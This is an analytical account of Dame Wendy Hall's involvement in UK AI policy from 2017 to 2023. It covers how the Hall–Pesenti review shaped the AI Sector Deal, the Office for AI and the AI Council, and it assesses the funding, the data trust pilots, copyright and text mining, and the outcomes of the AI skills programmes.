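# Wendy Hall and UK AI policy, 2017 to 2023: the AI Sector Deal, the Office for AI and the AI Council

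## The 2017 review and the AI Sector Deal

Dame Wendy Hall is a British computer scientist and Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton. She became known for her work on early hypertext systems and later helped to found web science, which studies the web as both a social and a technical system. She had advised governments for years before she worked on AI policy. She sat on the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology and was a founding member of the European Research Council's scientific council. Between 2017 and 2023 she was involved in most of the bodies and documents through which the UK government tried to build a national AI industry.

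Wendy Hall's part in UK AI policy began with a review she wrote with Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of BenevolentTech, the technology division of the London company BenevolentAI. The review came out on 15 October 2017. On 26 April 2018, the government published the AI Sector Deal, a package of commitments that it presented as its answer to the review.

### The commission

The government announced the review in its Digital Strategy of March 2017. Ministers asked the two authors how AI "can best thrive and grow" in the UK, according to *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), the government press release issued with the finished report. The answer was meant to inform policy in the departments for business and for culture and digital matters.

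*Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK* focuses on the industry, in line with its brief. Only one of the report's 18 recommendations, on explaining decisions made by AI systems, comes close to addressing AI regulation.

Ministers choose who writes an independent review of this sort and what it covers, but the reviewers reach their own conclusions, which are advice that the government need not follow. In a sector deal, government and companies in a selected industry both signed up to a list of actions meant to raise the sector's productivity. These deals were part of the Industrial Strategy, the economic plan that Theresa May's government published in November 2017. The strategy also named four "Grand Challenges": AI and data, clean growth, the future of mobility and the ageing society. The first four sector deals went to life sciences, construction, AI and the automotive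 industry.

The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* committed its partners to act where the review could only urge them to. But the Deal was a policy paper with no legal force, and many of its promises were to "explore", "support" or "work with". It also left the measures of success to be agreed later, as an early task for the Office for AI, the new unit that would deliver the package.

### Eighteen recommendations

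The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) divides the proposals into four groups, with three on access to data, six on the supply of skills, three on research, and six on the uptake of AI by companies and public services. Most name the body that should act, and several give a number. In the press release, Pesenti called them "deliberately specific" and identified data, skills and uptake as the fundamentals. Hall's statement focused on skills. The University of Southampton, where she worked, also emphasised skills, and its *Southampton Professor calls for UK to make the most of its AI capability* (2017) led with the call for Masters courses paid for by industry. This is weak evidence of who wrote what in a jointly signed report, but it fits Hall's appointment as AI Skills Champion the following year.

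The table compares each of the twelve recommendations that are not about skills with what the government and its partners promised in the Deal. "Softened" means that the Deal covers the subject but promises less than the review recommended.

| No. | The review's recommendation | What the Deal contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A programme to develop data trusts | A promise to "explore" them | Softened |
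| 2 | Open, machine-readable data from publicly funded research | More open public data in general, with no condition on research funding | Softened |
| 3 | A default right to mine published research | Nothing | Absent |
| 10 | The Alan Turing Institute as national institute for AI | Support for its expansion | Adopted |
| 11 | Clear and, where possible, common university terms for licensing inventions and forming spin-out companies | Nothing | Absent |
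| 12 | Joint planning and bargaining by research bodies over computing capacity | An advisory board on high-performance computing; a Cambridge supercomputer open to AI companies | Softened |
| 13 | An AI Council | An AI Council, with the Office for AI to support it | Adopted |
| 14 | A framework for explaining AI decisions, from the data protection regulator and the Turing Institute | Guidance from the same two bodies | Adopted |
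| 15 | A bigger export programme for AI businesses | More export support and trade missions | Adopted |
| 16 | Practical guidance for companies from techUK, the Royal Academy of Engineering and others | The same bodies, already at work on it | Adopted |
| 17 | A programme to prepare the public sector for AI | A £20 million fund for technology suppliers; pooling of existing work | Softened |
| 18 | Innovation-fund challenges open to AI, some of them using public-sector data | AI in future challenges; no promise about public-sector data | Softened |

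The Sector Deal adopted five of these recommendations, softened five and omitted two. On a generous reading, recommendations 17 and 18 could each move up one category, since both came with funding.

The AI Sector Deal left two gaps. It did not mention copyright or text and data mining, and it did not address the terms that British universities set for spin-out companies. The only spin-outs it mentioned were success stories from Edinburgh and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

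Both missing recommendations would have required someone else to give something up. Recommendation 3 needed a change in the law that would have disadvantaged publishers, and recommendation 11 called for universities to bring their separate licensing practices closer together. The five recommendations adopted in full needed a new committee, some guidance, or support for work already under way. The government gave no reason for either omission, so this is an inference from the pattern. It suggests that the Deal was better suited to distributing money and bringing people together than to resolving conflicts between their interests.

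### The right to read and the right to mine

Text and data mining means running software over large bodies of text or data to find patterns. The software usually has to copy the material to analyse it, and copyright restricts copying. UK law has allowed some of this copying since 2014. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains that researchers with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis, and that contract terms forbidding this are unenforceable. The research must be non-commercial, so a drug company needs the publishers' permission to mine journals even if it subscribes to them.

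Hall and Pesenti wanted the UK to move towards a rule that the right to read published research is also the right to mine it. They did not confine this to non-commercial work, but they said the mining should not lead to products that substitute for the original works. The proposal was fairly modest, covering research papers but not novels, songs or photographs.

The Deal did not include the proposal on text and data mining of copyright works, but the government later returned to the idea in a much broader form. In June 2022 it announced a copyright exception that would have allowed mining of any work for any purpose, then dropped the plan in early 2023 after protests from the creative industries. In December 2024 it opened a consultation on AI training, in which its preferred option was a broad exception with an opt-out for rights holders.

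The proposal for a broad copyright exception with an opt-out failed too. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, recorded 11,520 responses. Of those who stated a preference, 81% wanted licences to be compulsory in every case. Creative businesses feared losing control of their work, while many technology companies expected so many opt-outs that the exception would be of little use. The government said the exception was no longer its preferred option, and that it would not reform the law until it was confident that reform would meet its aims for the economy and for citizens.

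The law on text and data mining in 2026 is therefore still the one that Hall and Pesenti found inadequate in 2017. Since March, the government has focused mostly on creators' concerns. In August 2026 it responded to Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, by promising to look at best practice in telling creators what AI developers train on.

Getty Images lost a claim in the High Court against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the judge found no copies of Getty's works inside the model. Getty has since taken the case to the Court of Appeal, as the law firm Pinsent Masons describes in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The dispute is about bringing a model trained abroad into the UK, so the outcome will not settle whether a British company may mine a journal.

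The evidence on whether recommendation 3 would have grown the industry is weak either way, as the government admits. The large AI companies said in the consultation that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States, so a British exception might have changed little for them. Small British firms that train finished models further on specialist material were more likely to benefit, because they do that work in the UK, under UK law, and can less easily move it abroad. These firms were also the most relevant to the review's aim of growing a domestic industry.

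### What the £1 billion consisted of

Government press releases described the Deal as worth £1 billion. The policy paper gives "up to £0.95 billion", made up of up to £603 million in newly allocated funding and up to £342 million from existing budgets. That total excludes a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles.

More than a third of the package was therefore existing funding. The paper does not itemise this £342 million, but two of its lines add up to exactly that sum: £300 million that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public funder of research in those fields, had allocated to data science and AI, and £42 million from the EPSRC for the Turing Institute. If those are the two lines in question, all the existing funding came from the EPSRC.

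The £603 million is harder to take apart. The government described it as coming from government, industry and universities together, without giving the split. On the public side the paper lists these sums:

- £100 million for doctoral training centres
- £93 million for robotics and AI in extreme environments such as nuclear sites
- £20 million for AI in services such as law and insurance
- £20 million for the GovTech fund, which paid technology firms to work on problems in public services

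Taxpayers were to fund most of the £945 million. Companies were to add £69 million to the robotics programme, an estimated £60 million to the doctoral places and an anticipated £12 million to the services programme, and the Turing Institute's partners were giving it £30 million. These contributions come to £171 million, about 18% of the total.

Both of the £20 million funds described as "newly allocated" had already been announced in the Industrial Strategy the previous November, and the money from the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund still depended on the Treasury approving a business case.

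The paper also lists many private investments, including Google's planned headquarters at King's Cross, Amazon's growing British workforce and a London office for the Canadian company Element AI. The companies made these decisions themselves, some of them before the review. The investments are evidence that the UK was attracting AI businesses anyway, rather than results of the Deal.

### Data trusts, from recommendation to pilot

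Data trusts best illustrate what could happen to one of the review's recommendations on its way through government. Machine learning needs data, but much of the useful data is held by organisations that will not hand it over because it is personal, commercially sensitive or legally difficult to share. Recommendation 1 asked government and industry to deliver a programme to develop data trusts. The review described these optimistically as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" for exchanging data safely and to mutual benefit, although the programme had yet to develop them.

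Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, had already argued for data trusts in the *Guardian* in 2016, but he meant bodies that would look after data on behalf of the people it described. Hall and Pesenti's version served organisations that wanted to share data with each other. In their full report, they described a data trust as a set of relationships based on a repeatable framework, not a legal entity or institution.

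The Deal reduced the programme to a promise that the government would "explore data sharing frameworks such as Data Trusts". A later chapter uses bolder language, describing work with industry to "pioneer" them. Neither phrase came with a budget or target. Companies were to suggest uses for publicly held data when it was time for pilots.

The Office for AI and the public innovation agency Innovate UK paid the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes data sharing, to run three pilots between December 2018 and March 2019. One looked at images and sound recordings that might help catch illegal wildlife traders, another at data on food waste, and the third at city data in the London borough of Greenwich.

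The institute first redefined a data trust as a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data, which is nearly the opposite of what Hall and Pesenti had described. *Data trusts: lessons from three pilots* (2019) reported strong demand for the idea in many sectors and countries. But the lawyers who worked on the pilots concluded that trust law, under which trustees hold property for others, was a poor fit for data. In those four months, the project produced designs and advice but no working data trust.

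The follow-through was better than the word "explore" suggested. Recommendation 1, made in October 2017, had received public money and a published evaluation within eighteen months. But the pilots did little to get data to AI developers, which was the recommendation's purpose. They spent much of their effort on working out what a data trust was, a question the review had treated as more or less settled.

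### The Alan Turing Institute

Recommendation 10, on the Alan Turing Institute, was adopted more easily. The institute opened in 2015 as a national centre for data science, founded by EPSRC and five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London). Hall and Pesenti asked for it to become the national institute for AI as well, put AI at the centre of its mission, and expand beyond its five founding universities. The government backed the plan in the Deal, but the expansion had already begun, with eight new university partners.

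The Alan Turing Institute is still the national AI institute that the review asked for, but there is less agreement about what that role should be. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute urging it to concentrate on defence and national security and to change its leadership. His aim for it was narrower than that of Hall and Pesenti, who wanted it to raise the level of AI research across the country. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure two months after the letter. By the end of November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) had reported on an academic review that found the institute on the right trajectory after a turbulent period.

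### Did the review cause the Deal?

In the Deal, ministers wrote that the package "delivers on the recommendations" of the review and was "focused on" them. Hall and Pesenti also signed the foreword, alongside Greg Clark, the business secretary, and Matt Hancock, the culture secretary. Independent advisers rarely sign the government's reply to their advice, and doing so made Hall a public backer of the Deal as well as a source for it.

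All of this evidence comes from interested parties. The government had commissioned the review and would have wanted to be seen acting on it. The review's two authors wanted their proposals carried out, so they had good reason to endorse a package that contained most of them, even if it left out others.

Ministers had singled out AI as a major opportunity in the Industrial Strategy green paper of January 2017, two months before they announced the review. On the day the review came out, Clark said in a press release that the government would "continue to work with the sector" towards a deal, which suggests that talks had already begun, although the press release called the deal "potential". The government and the AI industry would probably have reached some agreement in 2018 even without Hall and Pesenti.

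The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, also gave this advice in *Machine learning*, a long report it published in April 2017, written by a working group under the statistician Peter Donnelly. The report called for more funded PhD places in machine learning, for research funders to pay for making data reusable, and for an immigration policy that would let specialists in. All three themes appear in both the review and the Deal. Where the two reports agree, nobody can say which of them influenced the government, and it may well have been both.

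Much of the package came from sources other than the review. The review did not cover robotics, and its 18 recommendations did not include the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the broadband and 5G money or the £2.5 billion investment fund at the British Business Bank.

The case for Hall and Pesenti's influence is much stronger on particular items. They proposed the AI Council, and Hall explained in a piece for the National Infrastructure Commission that they wanted it so that somebody would take the other recommendations forward. The job of writing the explainability guidance went to the two bodies they had named. The government explicitly credited the review for the guidance that techUK and its partners were preparing for companies. Data trusts entered government policy through recommendation 1. It seems most likely that ministers had already decided to do something for AI and had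 money to announce, and that the review gave them many of the specific measures.

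## The Office for AI and the AI Council

The Sector Deal promised to set up the AI Council that Hall and Pesenti had recommended, and added an Office for AI, which they had not proposed. The Office was a unit of civil servants who worked for ministers and carried out policy. The Council was a committee of outsiders, mostly academics and executives, who volunteered about two days a quarter to give advice.

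### Where the Office came from

The government announced the Office in the Industrial Strategy white paper of 27 November 2017, six weeks after the review came out. According to Silicon UK's *Government Industrial Strategy Targets AI, Data And Self-Driving Cars*, the Office's first job was to get more businesses using AI, starting with cyber security, life sciences, construction, manufacturing, energy and agriculture. The business and digital departments then advertised jointly for someone to run it. Computer Weekly reported a salary of £65,000 to £80,000 and deputy director grade, the lowest in the senior civil service, which suggests ministers had a fairly small unit in mind.

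In December 2017 the all-party parliamentary group on AI listed six of the many new bodies already announced, including the Office and the Council, and asked for someone to coordinate them, in Big Innovation Centre's *APPG AI Findings 2017* (2017).

Hall has since described the Office as part of what followed from her review, for instance in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The Office did come after the review, but the government proposed it. A council of volunteers would have needed some civil servants to support it anyway, so the Office and the Council fitted together well enough.

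### Three versions of the Council

The plan for the Council changed a good deal between the review and the Council's first meeting. The table's last column comes from the UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference*, which ministers approved and the Council adopted at that meeting.

| | Review (2017) | Sector Deal (2018) | Terms of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Strategic oversight group | Oversee and drive delivery of the Deal; advise government | Advise government; provide "high-level leadership" of the AI sector |
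| Ministers | A Cabinet-level champion, perhaps as co-chair | "Ministerial representation" | Attend at least once a year |
| Office for AI | Not proposed | Supports the Council and reports to it | Acts as secretariat; advises on priorities |

The review's version had the most political weight, because a Cabinet minister who co-chairs a committee has to read its papers and defend its conclusions to colleagues. "Ministerial representation" could mean a minister of any rank, but the Deal usefully added a requirement that the Office report regularly to the Council on progress.

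The Deal was muddled about who would check whom. In its implementation plan, the UK government gave the Office the lead in overseeing delivery, but a few lines later said the Council would oversee it. Ministers would also hold "challenge sessions" with the Office.

In November 2018 the government still described the Council as an overseer. The digital minister, Margot James, said in *Margot James speech at the Government Innovation Conference* that it would have the important task of making sure the Deal delivered. The Council no longer had that task by the time it met. Under its terms of reference, which do not mention the Sector Deal, members were to keep up a dialogue between industry, academia and government, advise on the responsible adoption of AI, share research expertise, look out for new technologies and work on public perception.

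### Could the Council hold the Office to account?

The Council probably could not formally assess the Office's performance, since it would have learned about that performance mostly from the Office itself. The Office arranged the Council's meetings, wrote its minutes and handled its papers. It advised on the Council's annual priorities and on which working groups to form, and it reviewed the membership with the chair. The working groups had to keep the Office informed of their likely findings as they went along.

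British government departments often supply the secretariat for the committees that advise them. This spares volunteers a lot of administration and brings advice to the officials who can use it. In this case the arrangement had few drawbacks for advisory work and was a problem only for the oversight role that the Deal had promised.

The Council had some leverage. Departments had to respond to its recommendations by the following meeting, and the chair could expect to meet both secretaries of state once a year. But the terms of reference gave members no right to demand documents or performance figures.

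Some council members would have been awkward overseers anyway. Sir Mark Walport ran UK Research and Innovation, the parent body of EPSRC, and Adrian Smith ran the Alan Turing Institute. Both organisations had a large stake in the Deal's research money, so the two men would have been judging programmes close to their own.

Hall presented the relationship as a partnership, telling the Lords inquiry that "with the Office for AI, we developed the 2021 strategy". At the same hearing, she argued for a new council that would "hold the Government's feet to the fire", a role the first council never formally had.

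### Ethics and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Hall and Pesenti kept ethical oversight out of the Council's remit because they saw a conflict of interest. The Council's purpose was to help AI grow in the UK, which made it poorly suited to decide which uses of AI are acceptable. The eventual membership supported their concern, since it included a co-founder of DeepMind, the head of Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory and the chief executive of Faculty, a British AI company.

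The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation took on the ethical work. The government announced it, with £9 million of funding, in the November 2017 Budget. The Budget text, as reproduced by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, described it as a "world-first advisory body" that would "lay the foundations for AI adoption". So the new body was also meant to promote AI, and it could only advise. Hall and Pesenti had wanted to separate promotion from ethical judgement, but the government did so only in part.

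The Council also had some involvement in ethics. At its first meeting, members agreed that it should try to work with the Centre on promoting AI ethics to the public. Dame Patricia Hodgson sat on both bodies. The government later thanked the Council for its advice on data ethics.

The Centre had difficulty getting departments to act on its work. One of its most developed projects was a standard for publishing information about the algorithms that public bodies use in decisions about people. A member of the Centre's advisory board told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that central government had not adopted the standard widely and that ministers had not promoted it in their 2023 white paper on AI regulation.

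### Fourteen months late

The Deal scheduled the Council's first meeting for the second quarter of 2018. The Council's chair was Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of CognitionX, a company that connects businesses with AI experts. The government did not name the other 21 members until 16 May 2019, in *Leading experts appointed to AI Council to supercharge the UK’s artificial intelligence*, and they first met on 9 September 2019, more than fourteen months after the planned quarter ended.

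Much of the Deal was under way by then. The same press release listed the first year's results, including 16 new Centres for Doctoral Training, the first industry-funded Masters places and the data trust pilots. All of this happened before the Council first met, and the Deal's first annual review was due in early 2019, before the Council had its full membership. The Council therefore cannot take much credit for launching the Sector Deal's programmes.

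The chair and the two secretaries of state invited members to join. Members sat as individuals, could not send deputies and served terms of up to three years. Hall joined as AI Skills Champion and welcomed the Council as one of her review's recommendations "coming into reality". The other members included six professors or heads of university centres, and people from Mastercard, Ocado, the BBC, the NHS and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation.

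Turnover on the Council was low. The final list of 19 members, on the UK government's *AI Council* page, includes 17 of the original 22. The other two were Adrian Joseph of BT and Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had left the Council.

### What the minutes record

Sixteen members came to the AI Council's first meeting, along with Matt Warman, a junior digital minister. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2019), they chose to concentrate on data, skills, and "narrative and perception", meaning how the public sees AI. Health was to be a focus across all three themes, because government departments wanted help there. Each theme would have a working group that could bring in people from outside the Council. Neil Lawrence led the data group with Martin Tisné of Luminate, and Hall led the skills group.

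The members still thought data trusts were worth developing further after the pilots. The Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, later published a study of three legal mechanisms for looking after data. The Council's other two publications were the AI Roadmap and a survey of people working in AI, which it ran with the Turing Institute.

The AI Council's second meeting, in December 2019, was informal, and officials could only listen because of restrictions on government activity before the general election. Early in the pandemic, members told the government what AI start-ups needed. The business secretary, Alok Sharma, joined for one item in December 2020. The minutes of the AI Council (2021) record that by May 2021 members had held round tables to inform the planned National AI Strategy and were talking to the Ministry of Defence about its own AI strategy.

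Nearly two years later, in April 2023, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, thanked the Council for its contribution to the white paper on AI regulation. In the notice announcing the Council's closure, the government said that the Council had played a "key role" in both the National AI Strategy and the white paper. This is only modest evidence of influence, because ministers had good reason to be gracious in such a notice.

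The minutes record that Hall attended the first and last meetings and several in between, and that she led the skills group. They do not show what she argued for, whether she persuaded anyone, or whether she was ever in the minority, because under the terms of reference they summarised discussions without attributing remarks, except where a conflict of interest had to be recorded. The only evidence on those points is what she and her colleagues have said elsewhere.

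### The Council closes

The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. Three days earlier, the government had named the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, a new team working on the safety of the most capable AI models. At the meeting, an official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over AI policy that year, said the department wanted a "more flexible structure". It would consult individual experts on AI and other technologies as issues came up. The minutes of the AI Council (2023) show that members asked for the new arrangement to provide "critical challenge" and a diversity of viewpoints.

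The UK government publicly announced the closure on 7 July in a short news story, *AI Council* (2023). Its two main reasons were that members' terms were ending and that DSIT wanted a wider group of advisers to complement the Taskforce. The government also pointed out that it had promised in the March white paper to review the Council's role.

The first reason is weak. Three-year terms that began in 2019 would have ended in 2022, but the Council continued for another year. The terms of reference allowed for a second term, which could have lasted until 2025. Even if the members' terms did end in 2023, the government could have appointed new members and kept the committee.

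The argument for flexibility is better. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and a volunteer committee that met every few months was a slow way to get advice on such a fast-moving field. One of its meetings in 2022 had lasted an hour. But the replacement was slow too. On 26 October 2023, four months after the committee's last meeting, the technology minister Paul Scully was still telling Parliament that DSIT "will be establishing" the wider group, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). Advisers whom a department consults separately also have less independence than a committee. They do not set an agenda together or agree on joint recommendations, and ministers do not have to answer them.

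Hall made much the same complaint to the Lords inquiry that October. She said she now got updates on government AI policy only through the press and her other advisory roles, and that no independent advisory board was taking the issue to government. She supported the Taskforce's work on safety but thought it too narrow to replace the Council. She wanted a new council with a much broader remit, possibly with different people.

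A year later Hall was blunter, telling a conference in Oxford that a "tech bro takeover" had pushed out the senior women who had helped run AI policy (UKTN, *AI policymaking captured by ‘tech bro takeover’, Professor Dame Wendy Hall warns*, 2024). Nine of the Council's 19 members had been women, including the chair, while the chair, director and three research directors of the new AI Safety Institute were all men. Those figures support Hall's point about who held the senior posts, but they do not show why the Council closed. Hall had lost her own seat on the Council, so she was not a neutral witness, although her account of no longer receiving updates is first-hand.

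The government also closed the eight-member independent board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September 2023, without a public announcement, according to Computing's *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board*. Lawrence, the board's interim chair, said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand, Computer Weekly reported. Within about three months, the government had closed both outside panels that grew out of the 2017 plans.

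The Office for AI lasted a little longer. By October 2023, Hall had heard that it was much bigger than before but working mainly on the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In a ministerial statement on 6 February 2024, the government dropped the name, saying that AI had become central to the work of the whole department (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2024). The Office became part of a new AI Policy Directorate in DSIT. On the same day, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

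### Who does these jobs in late 2026

The government broke up DSIT in July 2026. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the department had made sense and described most of the new arrangement as a return to what came before. AI is an exception, because responsibility for it moved to the centre of government. A new AI Taskforce there directs and carries out the national strategy, which was once the Office's job. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and minister, chairs the Taskforce and reports to the Prime Minister, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

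The UK now has a stronger version of the political champion that Hall and Pesenti proposed in 2017. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Independent advice is harder to find. In April 2026, Hall told MPs on the Business and Trade Committee that she did not know where the government got its advice on AI (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Lawrence, who appeared with her, thought that people with an interest in selling AI infrastructure dominated that advice. The changes announced since then have not included a new committee of outside experts on AI policy as a whole. The closest equivalent is a panel on responsible AI at the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's shared online services. Its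 members include Lawrence and Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Hall's university.

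## Hall as AI Skills Champion

In June 2018, two months after the Sector Deal came out, Matt Hancock announced three appointments. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, became an adviser to the Office for AI. Tabitha Goldstaub became chair of the AI Council and AI Business Champion, and Hall became AI Skills Champion.

### What a champion could do

In *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government described the two champions' job in one sentence. They would lead the AI and data Grand Challenge alongside ministers, engage "industry voices" and raise the challenge's profile.

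The word "lead" overstates Hall's role, because the announcement gave her no budget, staff or power to make decisions. The Office for AI was responsible for carrying out the strategy, and public funding bodies held the money for university places. Goldstaub had a committee to chair, while Hall had only a title until the Council met more than a year later.

The review's 18 recommendations did not include a skills champion. Hall welcomed the appointments as the government "taking forward one of the key recommendations of my review", by which she probably meant the Council. She was still AI Skills Champion in 2022.

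In public, Hall used the post mainly to promote AI training and back the government's programmes. In February 2019, ministers launched a package of Masters courses, PhDs and fellowships. Hall said she was delighted to see the review's recommendations "coming to life" and urged companies and universities to take part, according to Computer Weekly's *Government and IT industry-funded AI graduate education programme to be rolled out*.

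### Six recommendations on skills

Recommendations 4 to 9 of the review were about skills. The table shows what the government and its partners promised in response, and what followed.

| No. | The review's recommendation | What the Deal contains | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Public information to break down stereotypes and broaden participation | A promise to promote diversity with the AI Council | Scholarships for under-represented groups from 2020 |
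| 5 | Masters students sponsored by industry, 300 in the first cohort | Masters students funded by industry, starting with 200 a year | 125 scholarships and work placements in three years |
| 6 | Universities to explore demand for one-year conversion courses | A promise to "assess" such courses | At least 16,314 enrolments by 2025 |
| 7 | At least 200 extra PhD places, rising every year | 200 extra a year by 2020–21; at least 1,000 government-supported places at any one time by 2025 | 16 Centres for Doctoral Training, for 1,000 students over five years |
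| 8 | Advanced online courses leading to an MSc, for people with science and technology qualifications | No specific commitment | Some online conversion courses |
| 9 | Turing AI Fellowships, with a recruitment fund and openness to foreign experts | Ten initial fellows; twice as many "exceptional talent" visas | £46 million for fellowships |

The most ambitious promise was on PhDs. The first Masters cohort was a third smaller than the review proposed, but the intake became annual, so the total could still have overtaken the review's figure in the second year. Online study for people already qualified in a related field was the only proposal without a specific commitment, and Hall later complained about much the same gap.

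### Industry and the Masters places

Recommendation 5 depended on company funding. In February 2019 the government announced 200 places, sponsored by companies including DeepMind, QuantumBlack, Cisco and BAE Systems. It gave the Institute of Coding, a network of universities and employers, £394,000 over three years to match companies with universities.

The results were poor. In *Evaluation of the Industrial Masters in AI (IMAI) programme*, Campbell-Jack, Lillis and colleagues (2022) counted 125 scholarships and placements from 19 companies in three years. The target in the business case was 200 in the first year alone. Companies had put in about £1.3 million of the £5 million officials had expected.

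Even 125 is a generous count, because it combines scholarships, which paid for a student's course, with placements, which gave a student work experience. Only 46 of the 107 offers in the first two years included a scholarship. One company supplied 20 of the first year's 55 offers, but only to its own employees, under an existing arrangement with a university.

The Institute of Coding thought the programme gave good value, since companies spent more than three pounds for every pound of public money. But that ratio includes spending that Campbell-Jack and colleagues thought would have happened without the programme. They interviewed only 23 people and had no data on students, so they could not tell whether anyone had gone on to work in AI.

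The pandemic put some companies off sponsoring students. Others were reluctant because a company that sponsors a student has no guarantee that the student will come to work for it. Several preferred apprenticeships, which lead straight to a job and which large employers already pay for through a levy. Recommendation 5 seems to have assumed that a shortage of AI specialists would make companies willing to train them, but a shortage could just as easily make companies hope that others will do the training.

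### Doctoral places and fellowships

Companies were more willing to pay for PhDs. Times Higher Education reported that industry would contribute £78 million to the 16 doctoral centres, more than the £60 million estimated in the Deal. The 14 host universities added £23 million to the government's £100 million.

The figure of 1,000 PhD places appears in both the Deal and the later announcements, but with different meanings. In the Deal, the UK government promised to support at least 1,000 places "at any one time" by 2025. The later figure was the total number of students at the new centres over five years, or about 200 new starters a year. Bristol's centre, for example, planned to train at least 50 researchers over five intakes, according to the University of Bristol's *University awarded an additional Centre for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence*.

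If each student took about four years, the centres would have had around 800 students at once, and the government would have needed about 200 more elsewhere to reach its target. That was probably achievable, as nearly 400 people had started AI PhDs in 2015, before any of these centres existed. Ministers also promised "450 new PhD places" in the Deal, without explaining how that figure fitted with the others.

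The figures for the Turing AI Fellowships are also hard to compare. The Deal promised ten initial fellows, and the February 2019 package offered five fellowships. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (May 2021) cited £46 million of funding but gave no number of fellows.

### Conversion courses, from idea to enrolment

Under Recommendation 6, one of the review's most cautious, universities would only explore whether there was demand for one-year Masters courses in AI for graduates of other subjects. The government and the higher education funding council had already paid for 45 pilot conversion courses in engineering, computing and data science in 2015. The data science courses attracted students especially well, according to Mellors-Bourne (2024), who evaluated the later AI programme for the Careers Research & Advisory Centre (CRAC), a charity.

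The government soon moved from assessing the idea to funding it. WiredGov's *Greater diversity of AI MSc students holds the key* reports that in June 2019 the government promised up to 2,500 places and £13.5 million. A year later the UK government (2020) announced courses at 28 universities and colleges. Of the £13.5 million, £3.5 million went on developing courses and £10 million on 1,000 scholarships of £10,000 each, mainly for women, Black students and disabled students.

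By 2023, 7,604 people had enrolled, about three times the target. But the share already living in the UK fell from 56% in the first year to 14% in the third. About 2,100 of the 7,604 came from the UK, and the rest were international students. Students paid most of the cost themselves. Mellors-Bourne estimated the universities' fee income at around £100 million, and very few of the students he surveyed had help from an employer.

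It is harder to say how many of these people studied AI because of the programme. In its first year, the number of people starting postgraduate AI and data science courses across the UK doubled, from 3,905 to 7,885. The funded courses took 1,393 of the 7,885, equal to about 35% of the increase, so most of the growth was on courses the programme did not fund.

For the second year, the evaluation gives a much more flattering figure of 87%, which compares the programme's whole intake with the growth in student numbers nationally. The programme's intake grew by about 1,160, roughly 40% of the national increase.

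Many of the students might have found another course anyway. In the student survey, 52% said they had also applied for other postgraduate study, and 38% had applied for a similar conversion course. The evaluation showed that universities set up more than 30 new courses and that most of the students who enrolled finished, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show how many would have trained in AI without the programme.

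### Did the graduates get AI jobs?

The programme aimed to add 2,500 people to the UK's AI and data science workforce by autumn 2023. The Office for Students, the universities regulator, says on its web page *Postgraduate conversion courses in data science and artificial intelligence* that the programme exceeded this target, but the figures it gives are for enrolments and expected graduates. The regulator's own evaluator could not measure how many people had entered the workforce.

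The best evidence on jobs comes from 265 graduates who answered a survey soon after finishing. Of these, 45% had a new job or a job offer, 8% had started a doctorate and 36% were still looking for work. Most of the jobs involved AI or data, and 95% of those in work were in the UK. About half of the respondents therefore had the kind of outcome the government wanted.

The target may well have been met. Up to 5,000 people had probably graduated by the time of the report, and half of that would be 2,500. But only about one in ten graduates replied to the survey, and people with good news may have been more likely to reply.

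The second phase ran from 2023 to 2025, and its early job results look weaker. In a survey of 239 graduates for CRAC's *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026), 29% had a new job or offer and 46% were still looking. The two samples are small and differ in their mix of students, so the drop may be smaller than it seems.

### What the scholarships did for diversity

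The evidence on diversity is better, because CRAC compared the programme's second phase with similar courses outside it. The figures below are for students who started in 2023–24.

| | Scholarship students | Other students on funded courses | Students on comparison courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% | 36% | 33% |
| Declared a disability | 31% | 6% | 6% |
| Black (UK students only) | 37% | 15% | 14% |

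Students without a scholarship were much like those on the comparison courses. Almost all the extra diversity came from the scholarships, which is unsurprising because universities awarded them largely on diversity grounds.

The comparison still does not show what would have happened without the money. A woman who won a scholarship might otherwise have paid for a similar course at another university. In that case, her award would make the funded course more diverse but not the field as a whole. In the first phase, half of the UK scholarship holders surveyed said they would not have enrolled without the award. If they were right, the scholarships brought new people into AI, though perhaps only one for every two awards.

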